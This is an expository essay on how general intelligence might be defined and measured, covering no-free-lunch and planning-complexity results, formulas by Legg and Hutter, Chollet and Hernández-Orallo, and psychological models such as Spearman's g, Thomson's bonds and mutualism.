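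The theorem's average counts all eight rows equally. People often conclude from it that there can be no general-purpose learner, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue for specialised AI, but the result changes if some rows are more likely than others. Suppose nearby points tend to share a label, so that the two rows with three matching labels have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. The copier is then right two-thirds of the time and the contrarian one-third.

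If all labellings are equally likely, nothing a learner finds out about one case is evidence about another. Most such worlds are noise, and an animal in one of them would gain nothing from having a memory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than themselves.

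*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks have biases suited to it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* examines one such bias, a preference for simple functions, using functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. This preference gives no advantage on average across all 2¹²⁸ such functions (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). But when there is reason to expect a target function simpler than the most complex ones, the preference can help a learner do much better than chance.

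This is a strong reply, but a simple pattern can still be hard to learn. A message in a good cipher may have a short description (the original text, the key and the rules of the cipher) and still look like noise to anyone without the key. Levin similarly points out that a short, fast program may well have produced a set of scientific data, but that finding the program is a search problem and may be hard.

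The theorem supports the claim that every learner has a limited range, because a learner can do better than chance only by assuming something about the world. But it sets no useful limit on how wide that range can be, because the assumption can be as broad as "the world is fairly orderly", which may hold for nearly everything anyone wants to learn. The theorem doesn't count against Deutsch either. Random labels have no explanation, so a universal explainer that can't predict them hasn't failed to explain anything.

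### Problems that are hard for everyone

Other theorems concern how quickly the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Planning is a good example, since almost anything an intelligent agent does involves choosing actions in a sensible order. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies a simple model in which the world consists of conditions that are either true or false. Each action requires certain conditions to hold and then changes others, and a plan is a list of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

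In Bylander's example, block C sits on block A, while A and block B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that puts B on C first makes A even harder to reach. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Even this toy problem has 12 conditions and 18 actions.

Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that no method solves all such problems in time that grows no faster than that. Deciding whether a plan exists stays just as hard when each action requires at most two conditions and changes at most two. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers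 still don't know exactly how hard it is when each action requires only one condition and changes only one.

Sometimes the plan itself is too long. Imagine a row of lamps, all off, each with a button that works only when its lamp is off and every lamp to its right is on. Pressing it lights the lamp and turns off all those to its right. Getting three lamps all on takes seven presses. Getting 30 all on takes just over a billion, or about 34 years at one press a second, and no shorter sequence works. A clever agent could work out how many presses it needs, which a stupid one might not, but both would have to make them all.

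Some people have argued that this puts a low ceiling on what any intelligence can achieve. The writer Ramez Naam pointed out that many important problems become exponentially harder as they grow, and inferred that an AI could not improve itself explosively. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the independent writer Gwern, spells out the argument that because intelligent agents mostly face hard problems, even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, and therefore gains only slightly more.

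Gwern objects that most of the theorems concern exact solutions in the worst case, which agents rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, Deutsch's example of a problem too big for unaided people, is much easier if the route only has to be good rather than the best. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. They have also solved problems with up to 85,900 cities exactly, since the problems that come up in practice are often much easier than the worst case. Agents can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they put markings on the floor for robots that can't see well.

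Rearranging blocks is another example. Finding the shortest plan for a large pile is hard in the worst case, but anyone can put all the blocks on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This never takes more than two moves per block.

Small advantages can also add up to large ones. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating with Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. Their ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94 per cent of single games and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. An agent that solves only slightly harder problems than its rivals may beat them nearly every time.

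Gwern's appeal to faster hardware is less convincing for exponential problems. As with truth tables, a machine a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more lamps in the same time. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability. That is too strong, because no hardware will ever let anyone light 200 lamps this way. But these limits apply to both people and machines, so they can't show which of two agents is more intelligent.

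Bylander, by contrast, argued that a theory can't explain intelligence if it requires intractable computations, because no creature has time to carry them out. He had found three kinds of planning problem that computers can always solve quickly, and the three seemed to need quite different methods, so he expected the study of general planning to become the study of many special kinds of planning. This fits the view that general intelligence is a set of special intelligences.

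Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had language models write a Python program for each planning domain, meant to handle any problem in that domain. These programs solved more planning-competition problems than standard planners did with the same time and memory. Each program was a specialist, as Bylander expected, but a general-purpose language model had written it. The models sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced the ordinary words in a problem, which makes it less likely that they were just recalling solutions from their training data.

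### General for which tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) draws on all these kinds of result to argue that "general" has no absolute meaning. It defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a set of tasks, a probability distribution over the tasks, a way of scoring performance and a budget. The agent has to meet nine conditions. One, breadth, requires it to reach a set score on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed rate of failure. Others cover learning new tasks, transferring what it has learned, and knowing how confident to be.

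Majumdar concludes that calling a system "AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks and the budget, and that forecasts of AGI without them are category errors. This is sensible advice, but the theorems may not support all of it.

His main theorem is that an agent can count as AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he takes an agent that does well on one task and badly on another, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The agent then passes under a distribution containing only the first task and fails under one containing only the second. This follows directly from including the distribution in the definition. If someone defined "tall" relative to a population, they could prove in the same way that nobody is tall in an absolute sense, but people would still have heights in centimetres. A distribution with only one task is also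 a strange test of generality.

Another theorem is that an agent's lowest possible average score, over all distributions on a finite set of tasks, is its score on its worst task. The theorem is correct, but Majumdar is wrong to conclude that it rules out every standard of AGI that is independent of the distribution. An agent that scores 0.9 on every task averages 0.9 under every distribution, so it meets a standard of 0.8 under all of them.

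He also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make an agent lose its status as AGI, but his proof requires a change larger than δ. If an agent fails on 1 per cent of tasks and the standard allows 5 per cent, the share of tasks it fails must rise by more than four percentage points before it falls short. His claim holds only for an agent already at the limit. A related theorem about robustness treats any deterioration, however rare, as a breach of the standard. Since the standard allows a certain share of exceptions, the proof works only if that share is zero.

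Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can always determine correctly whether an agent is AGI, and so no agent can reliably certify itself. He relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But the theorem covers programs that may run for ever, while Majumdar's agents have limited resources. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, a tester could in principle run the agent on each task and add up the scores. This might take an impractical amount of computation, but his claim requires it to be impossible even in principle.

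One of Majumdar's results does matter in practice. It limits how far an agent's average score on a sample of tasks can differ, in expectation, from its average over the whole distribution. The more the agent has learned about the particular tasks in the sample, the looser the limit. If that amount stays the same, quadrupling the number of tasks halves the limit. The result bounds how misleading a test can be, though Majumdar presents it as a bound on transfer. An appendix does contain a bound on transfer, but it implies that practice on independently drawn tasks never helps with a new one. If so, no agent could meet his condition that such practice must help.

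The best support for Majumdar's advice is therefore that rankings can change with the weights, as they did for abilities A and C. But if one system does at least as well as another on every task within the same budget, no distribution of weights across the tasks can rank it lower.

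## Attempts to define intelligence as a measurable quantity

Once someone has fixed the tasks, their weights and the budget, comparing two systems takes only arithmetic. Several researchers have tried to fix some or all of these in advance, with formulas meant to apply to any person, animal or machine. The formulas differ in what they add up, how they weight it, and whether they lower a system's score for being slow or using a lot of resources.

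### A sum over every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) derived the best-known formula from definitions by psychologists and other experts, which they summarised as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In Legg and Hutter's model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, but a player who notices that the coins are biased may do better with another guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester, like a dog trainer, can't assume that the subject understands instructions.

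The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which the formula treats purely as a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, at least as probabilities, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
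- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

The cap on rewards means that Legg and Hutter don't have to choose a rate for discounting later rewards. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 on every turn, while another earns 0.2 a turn for 80 turns of exploration and 1.0 a turn after that. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Any fixed discount rate would favour one type of agent or the other. Legg and Hutter didn't want an adjustable number in their definition, so they let the timing of rewards vary between environments, as long as the total stays within 1.

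The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but it gives 58 for the fifth. People who write intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

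Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it does well only at chess, and chess is one environment among infinitely many. A program that merely records which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit some regularity in a great many environments. It would still fail in an environment that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time. A program that also remembers its previous action can succeed there, so it scores higher still. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suggest that people might not do much better than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from human sense organs.

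AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those may still be running with no sign of whether they will ever stop. Even if K were known, calculating the expected rewards would take far too long.

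Υ makes generality a matter of degree and puts every agent on a single scale. The "no free lunch" theorem doesn't apply to it, since it doesn't weight all environments equally. But the weights fall so steeply with complexity that the simplest environments dominate the sum. A game whose shortest description is 1,000 bits would add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score.

### The choice of reference machine

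The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. A few extra bits hardly matter for a description a million bits long, but they can matter a great deal for the short descriptions that dominate Υ.

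Suppose agent X's expected reward is 0.9 in environment F and 0.1 in environment G, and agent Y's is 0.1 in F and 0.9 in G. On one machine, F takes 3 bits to describe and G takes 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. These two environments add about 0.114 to X's score and 0.027 to Y's. On a machine where F takes 6 bits and G takes 3, they add about 0.027 to X's score and 0.114 to Y's.

Legg and Hutter conceded that the ranking of agents could change in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machines were simple, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose the right reference machine.

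In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that the problem is much worse when any universal machine can serve as the reference machine. For any computable agent, however foolish, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. There are also reference machines on which an AIXI built for a different machine scores close to the minimum. These machines give a very short code to an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once the agent departs from one particular way of behaving. An agent therefore scores well if it happens to behave that way and badly if it explores.

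These machines are contrived, and someone could reasonably refuse to use them. But choosing a reference machine is another way of choosing weights for the environments, so the refusal has to rest on a judgement about which environments are natural or important, and the formula was supposed to replace that judgement.

### Why Legg and Hutter leave out the cost

Many definitions of intelligence include a limit on time or computation. Legg and Hutter call this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If such limits are unavoidable, they apply to every real agent, and the definition doesn't need to include them. If they are avoidable, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We also don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we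 would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

They apply the same reasoning to Block's machine, which has memorised every conversation. If it succeeded in a wide range of environments, they would not care whether it used a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing achievement by brain size, but not against giving the rat and the person the same problem and the same ten minutes. Time limits would add something to Υ, because the agent and the environment take turns without a clock, and the environment waits however long the agent thinks. The two computers that fill in truth tables would get the same score if they gave the same answers, even if one of them took 34 years. Υ therefore measures in-principle capability as far as time is concerned.

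Υ does account for one resource, the agent's experience. An agent that needs fewer turns to discover which actions are rewarded will usually collect more reward and so score higher. Legg and Hutter consider efficiency an important goal for AI research, but they don't think it belongs in the definition of intelligence.

### Dividing by resources

In a 2008 blog post, Eliezer Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization and suggested measuring it by dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it uses. He disagreed with a senior AI researcher who had suggested measuring intelligence by the resources themselves: memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. The suggestion reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as produced when they should count them as spent. In Yudkowsky's view, a system's optimization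 power depends on how small a target it can hit among the possible outcomes. If there are 1,024 outcomes and the system reliably brings about one of the best four, it has narrowed them down by a factor of 256, or 8 bits.

Ben Goertzel's "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" (2010) uses a sum like Legg and Hutter's, with each achievement similarly divided by the computation it took. The sum covers combinations of environments and goals. Its weights are meant to reflect the circumstances in which the agent operates, so they need not depend on simplicity.

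François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) divides by knowledge and experience instead. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated set of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what the training examples alone would suggest. Priors are the parts of a solution that the system has from the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The full formula averages over tasks and ways of training, and lets the tester weight the tasks by their value and the level of skill required.

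Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, in made-up units, and both start with priors of 0.2. The one that needs 0.4 of experience scores 1, and the one that needs 1.0 scores 0.5. If programmers write all of a chess program's chess knowledge into it, the program scores poorly however well it plays, because that knowledge counts as priors. This fits the complaint that Deep Blue's skill belonged mostly to its programmers. Chollet mentions that computation, time, energy and risk could also be counted, but leaves them out of the main formula. Like Υ, the full version relies on shortest programs and can't be computed exactly. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles as a practical approximation.

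### Two systems that change places

The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that dividing by resources "really won't do". He proposed thinking in terms of a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for each combination of its inputs and features. Unlike a single ratio, this function shows how much output rises when one input increases and the rest stay the same.

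Suppose system A solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks on a budget of $1 per task and 60 per cent on $100. System B solves 20 per cent on $1 and 90 per cent on $100. A scores higher on the small budget but lower on the large one. If each system's score rises by a steady amount with every tenfold increase in spending, their scores are equal at about $6.30 per task.

Neither order is the true one. Dividing the scores by the cost gives a worse measure. A on $1 gets 40 points per dollar and B on $100 gets 0.9, which would make A on the small budget 44 times as intelligent as B on the large one, although A fails at most of the tasks and B solves nearly all of them. Averaging over the two budgets doesn't settle the order either, because budgets need weights just as tasks do. B leads by 55 to 50 if the budgets count equally, but A leads if the $1 budget gets more than 60 per cent of the weight.

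A buyer can still choose sensibly by deciding what a solved task is worth. If it is worth $50, A on $1 is the better purchase. If it is worth more than $198, B on $100 is better, because the extra 50 percentage points are then worth more than the extra $99. So the answer depends on how much the buyer values success, which is not a property of either system.

Another commenter on the post pointed out that efficiency and power differ. If a supercomputer thinks at the level of a third-grade pupil, and a phone thinks at the level of a second-grade pupil while using a thousandth of the resources, people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent. This agrees with Legg and Hutter's remark about the rat.

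Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that production functions have problems of their own. Economists can use market prices to value outputs, but an intelligent system's output may be a hypothesis or a plan for rescuing an economy. Creative minds also find ways around the intermediate steps that an economist would measure. Both difficulties are real, but they affect Yudkowsky's own ratio as much as Hanson's function, because the ratio also requires measuring what the system achieved and what it used. Neither difficulty is a reason to reject Hanson's advice to look at the whole curve.

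### Counting resources without dividing

A definition can include resources by holding them fixed. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian did this in 1995 with bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environments. Time passes while the program computes, so a slow calculation can make it miss an opportunity. One of their examples is a mail sorter that has to read each handwritten postcode before the next letter arrives. The most accurate method is useless if it takes too long, and on a faster machine a different program may be best.

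Unlike Υ, bounded optimality separates the quality of a program from the quality of its hardware. A modest program may be the best possible one for a cheap chip, while a much more capable program wastes most of an expensive computer's capacity. But the definition covers only whether a program is the best for its machine, so it doesn't rank programs that run on different machines. Ranking those requires comparing how well they perform.

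Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a test that someone could administer. The examiner has only a small sample of environments and a limited number of turns in each, so the environments must react immediately and distinguish good agents from bad ones. The test adapts to the level of the system taking it. The examiner can stop at any time and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test is meant for systems of any speed.

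Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. They also offer versions of the test that take time into account and versions that ignore it. This is a sensible way to treat the dispute about speed, because readers can tell what a score means if the tester states which version was used. The test can also measure narrower abilities if the tester restricts the environments. For instance, when actions affect only the rewards and not what the agent observes next, the test measures sequence prediction without planning.

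### Success plotted against difficulty

All these measures combine the difficulty of the tasks a system can do with how evenly it performs across tasks of equal difficulty. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates the two, calling the first capability and the second generality. In this sense, a fully general agent succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. An assistant that could do every simple task but no harder ones would be general without being very capable.

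The variation in an agent's scores is an obvious measure of evenness, but it means little unless we know how difficult the tasks are. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an earlier report on the same idea, gives an example of two agents that both average 0.8 over five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on all of them, while the other is perfect on four and gets zero on the fifth. The first seems more general, but if the fifth task is far harder than the rest, we would expect an agent to fail it.

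The 2021 method therefore starts by giving each task a difficulty h, a number from zero upwards. For each level of difficulty, ψ(h) is the agent's average success, from 0 to 1. Plotting ψ against h gives a curve, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate everything else from it:

- Capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh.
- The moment, M = ∫h·ψ(h) dh, gives successes on harder tasks more weight. Dividing it by Ψ gives H, the average difficulty of the agent's successes.
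- Spread is S = √((2H − Ψ)Ψ), which equals √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is Γ = 1/S.

If an agent succeeds at every task up to difficulty Ψ and at no harder task, the average difficulty of its successes, H, is half of Ψ. Then 2H − Ψ is zero, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Moving any success from an easy task to a harder one raises H and therefore the spread.

To allow comparisons between tests, they also define a normalised generality, γ, which runs from −1 to +1. If the hardest task has difficulty q, an agent with the same success rate at every difficulty has S² = Ψ(q − Ψ) and a γ of 0. The least general agent with the same capability fails all the easy tasks and solves all the hardest, which doubles S² and gives a γ of −1. The printed formula for γ takes the square root of a negative number whenever γ should be above 0. Getting the stated range requires taking the square root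 of the absolute value of 1 − S²/(Ψ(q − Ψ)) and then restoring the sign.

Some invented agents show how the figures behave when difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

| The agent solves | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality Γ | Normalised γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Everything up to 3, half from 3 to 7, nothing above | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Half of the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
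| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |
| Everything up to 2, nothing above | 2 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| 80 per cent of the tasks at every level | 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first four agents are equally capable but differ in generality. The fifth is fully general but not very capable, and the last is the most capable of the six but only moderately general. An agent can also become more capable without becoming less general if its whole curve moves to the right.

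Fully general agents are easy to compare because if one solves a task, it also solves every easier task. The more capable of two such agents solves everything the other does, so it ranks higher whatever weights the tasks have. The problem of comparing abilities A and C, which covered overlapping ranges, can arise only when at least one agent is not fully general.

### People, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to a varied collection of results. The last column of the table below gives the correlation between normalised generality and capability. This correlation would be strongly negative if agents could become more capable only by specialising.

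| Test | Subjects | Mean γ | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dots in mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Completing letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques and 6 types of neural network | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, difficulty from similar flowers | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
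| Classifying irises, difficulty from a decision tree | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |

In the maze test, capability barely predicted generality. About 13 per cent of the people had a γ below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. Some may have used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. Others were very general, even though no single statistical factor explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation between people. An individual can therefore be general in this sense even if the general factor in the population is weak.

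The letter series show the separation between capability and generality most clearly. An easy series is a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the answer is g, because two patterns alternate. The difficulty of each series is measured by Levin's Kt, the lowest sum of program length and the logarithm of running time among programs that produce the series. This is roughly the logarithm of the time that Levin's universal search would need. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved difficult series that followed the pattern they were built for and missed easy ones that followed another. A program that always answers with the same letter had low capability and, with one exception, low generality.

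Another test placed people and simple learning programs in the same artificial environments. The two groups had similar capability, but the programs were more general than the people.

The object-recognition test gave a very different result. Capability and generality were almost perfectly correlated, and people scored highest on both. People and macaques always got more than 60 per cent of the easiest images right, and none of the networks did. But the test had a narrow range of difficulty and compared only eight groups, with averages for 1,472 people and 5 monkeys, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect the design may have produced the high correlation.

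The rats had to pick out a new smell from those they had already met, with up to 72 smells to remember. Most of the curves plotting success against the number of smells were nearly flat, so the number of smells was a poor predictor of whether a rat would succeed. This is evidence against a fixed memory capacity in this task, where researchers often assume that a rat performs perfectly until its memory is full and then fails.

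These results support the claim that capability and generality can vary separately, and they give little support to the idea that greater capability requires less generality. They provide much less evidence about general intelligence in the ordinary sense, because each test covers one kind of task, and someone who is fully general at mazes may be unable to complete a letter series.

### Who decides what is difficult?

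The method needs a measure of difficulty, though not a population of subjects or a list of weights. The choice of measure can change the results, as it did when programs had to tell three species of iris apart by the length and width of their petals and sepals. By one measure, a flower was difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to another species. The other measure was the number of tests a decision tree applied before classifying the flower. With the same flowers and programs, the more capable programs tended to be less general under the first measure and slightly more general under the second.

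When a task has no obvious measure of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues can derive one from the results of other agents, as they did for the orangutans. The orangutans' high generality is partly to be expected, since a task counts as easy when most of the subjects do well at it. If testers based all their measures of difficulty on human results, "general" would come to mean "good at what people find easy". A system with the unfamiliar pattern of strengths that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence would then look specialised, even if its range was enormous.

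A better basis is the amount of time, memory or computation that a task requires, which is what Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mean when they link generality to limited resources. Suppose a task of difficulty h requires h units of effort. An agent with 100 units can solve a hundred tasks of difficulty 1 or ten of difficulty 10. If all the tasks are equally common and equally valuable, it should learn the easy ones first, which makes its curve general. If the difficult tasks are much more valuable, it should specialise. However, the formulas do not account for resources. They use the success recorded in the test, whatever resources the subjects had, so a fair comparison of people and machines would need a separate curve for each level of resources.

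This kind of generality answers the objection that nothing finite can be general because nothing finite can do everything. Losing to the best chess program doesn't make Magnus Carlsen less general, provided that the positions he misplays are harder than the ones he plays well. But it doesn't address Deutsch's concern, which is whether a mind can go on to create explanations it does not yet have. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested only existing skills. They think the method could extend to learning, with difficulty depending on what a system already knows and how much help it gets, but they describe this as a research programme for years to come. Even then, the formulas would work only if the area under the curve was finite, so they could not score a mind that could succeed at every difficulty, as Deutsch believes people could with enough time and memory.

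## Studies of people and other animals

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. This is one of the oldest findings in intelligence testing, and many psychologists have taken it as evidence of a single general ability that some people have more of than others.

### Spearman's general factor

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared how well schoolchildren did in their lessons with how finely they could distinguish sounds and other sensations. He used correlations, which are 1 when two sets of results agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. At one preparatory school, the pupils' standing in Classics correlated at 0.83 with their standing in French, at 0.70 with mathematics and at 0.66 with their ability to tell musical pitches apart.

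Spearman's explanation was that each score combines a general factor, now called g, with a specific factor that affects only that test. If the specific factors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with g. For example, two tests that correlate with g at 0.6 and 0.7 should correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work, works backwards from the correlations between tests to a factor that could have produced them. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, Spearman had trouble defining g but believed it tapped into "mental energy".

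The pattern has held up well. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that g typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in people's test scores, and cites an analysis of more than 460 data sets that supports the pattern. Differences in g also predict school results, job performance and even health better than any single specific ability does. The rest of the variation in scores comes from narrower abilities and from peculiarities of the tests, so two people with the same g can have quite different strengths.

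### The same correlations from many abilities

An intelligence score can be useful even if it doesn't measure one ability. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) report in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general factor. In Thomson's model, the mind has many independent elements, or bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them.

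Suppose there are 10,000 elements, and a person's score on a test is the total strength of the elements it uses. One test uses 36 per cent of them, or 3,600, and another uses 49 per cent, or 4,900. On average, random samples of these sizes share 1,764 elements. The correlation between the tests is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

1,764 ÷ √(3,600 × 4,900) = 0.42

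The proportions alone also give 0.42, since that is √(0.36 × 0.49). This matches Spearman's model because 0.36 is 0.6 squared and 0.49 is 0.7 squared. Spearman would say g accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in the first test, while Thomson would say the test uses 36 per cent of the mind's elements. *Measuring mental capacity* shows how to fit a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores. It concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different things about how the brain works.

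Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman. He points out that Thomson never claimed that his model described how the mind physically operates, and argues that the model amounts to a restatement of Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. Thomson's model does have a general quantity of a sort, the total strength of a person's elements, because someone whose elements are mostly strong will do well on most tests. But the two models make different predictions about changing a mind, since strengthening one of Thomson's elements would help only with the tests that use it, whereas raising Spearman's g would help with all of them.

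*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. For instance, a child with a large vocabulary follows explanations more easily and so gets more practice in reasoning, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean.

The mathematics comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other. In a simplified version with two abilities, each grows until it reaches its own limit plus one-fifth of the other's final level. A person with limits of 10 and 5 ends up with abilities of about 11.5 and 7.3. If the two limits are uncorrelated and vary equally across a population, the final abilities still correlate at 0.38. With many abilities, factor analysis would find a g, even though no child has a general ability that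 produces it.

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which is closer to Spearman's account. In their view, every test requires some processes specific to its subject, plus executive processes such as controlling attention and holding information in mind. Many kinds of test use the same executive processes, so the scores correlate even if no single process contributes to all of them. A weak executive process also limits performance in a way that other strengths can't make up for. Suppose someone gets the attention part of a puzzle right half the time and the spatial part right nine times in ten. If the two parts are independent, that person will solve 45 per cent of such puzzles, and perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50 per cent. The theory fits the average correlation of 0.72 that Burkart and colleagues give between g and working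 memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time.

Scores from a single occasion can't show why abilities correlate, because very different mechanisms can produce the same correlations, so researchers have followed people over time. Among 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, those who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better initial reasoning also predicted larger gains in vocabulary. A mutualism model, in which abilities help each other grow, fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor. But the study covered only two abilities and began after most of childhood. Something unmeasured, such as the quality of people's schooling, might also have affected both abilities.

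All these explanations treat ability as a matter of degree. They disagree about whether the scores reflect one quantity or many, so the discovery of g does not settle whether the categorical or the scalar view is right.

### Level, range and speed

A low score on a timed test could mean that the questions were too hard or that the time was too short. In the 1920s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike separated three things that an ordinary test score combines: level, the difficulty of the hardest tasks a person can do; range, the number of tasks they can do at a given difficulty; and speed, how quickly they do them. He thought that more of any one meant more intelligence, if the other two were equal. Together, level and range give roughly the curve of success against difficulty that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later used to measure generality.

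Suppose a test has 40 questions, five at each of eight levels of increasing difficulty. Anna can answer everything through level 6 and takes one minute per question. Ben can answer everything, but takes two minutes per question. After an hour, both have 30 correct answers, so an examiner who set a one-hour limit would conclude that they had the same ability.

Thurstone (1937), in *Ability, motivation, and speed*, defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have a 50 per cent chance of completing a task in infinite time, so speed plays no part in the definition. In his account, motivation affects how fast people work but not the difficulty of the tasks they can eventually complete.

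Nobody can give a test with infinite time, so a tester would have to extrapolate. Suppose a woman solves 30 per cent of the puzzles at a certain difficulty within five minutes, 45 per cent within ten, 53 per cent within 20 and 56 per cent within 40. Her success rate seems to be levelling off above 50 per cent, so puzzles of that difficulty are within her ability. If it had levelled off at 40 per cent, they would be beyond her ability.

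Thurstone's definition concerns what people can do in principle, at least as far as time is concerned, but it still makes ability a matter of degree. Ignoring time limits therefore does not by itself make ability all or nothing. Like the formulas of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, though, the definition gives no score to a mind that would eventually succeed at every level of difficulty, as Deutsch believes people could. A curve that flattens within an hour would not refute Deutsch, since the person might have given up or might learn a better method next year.

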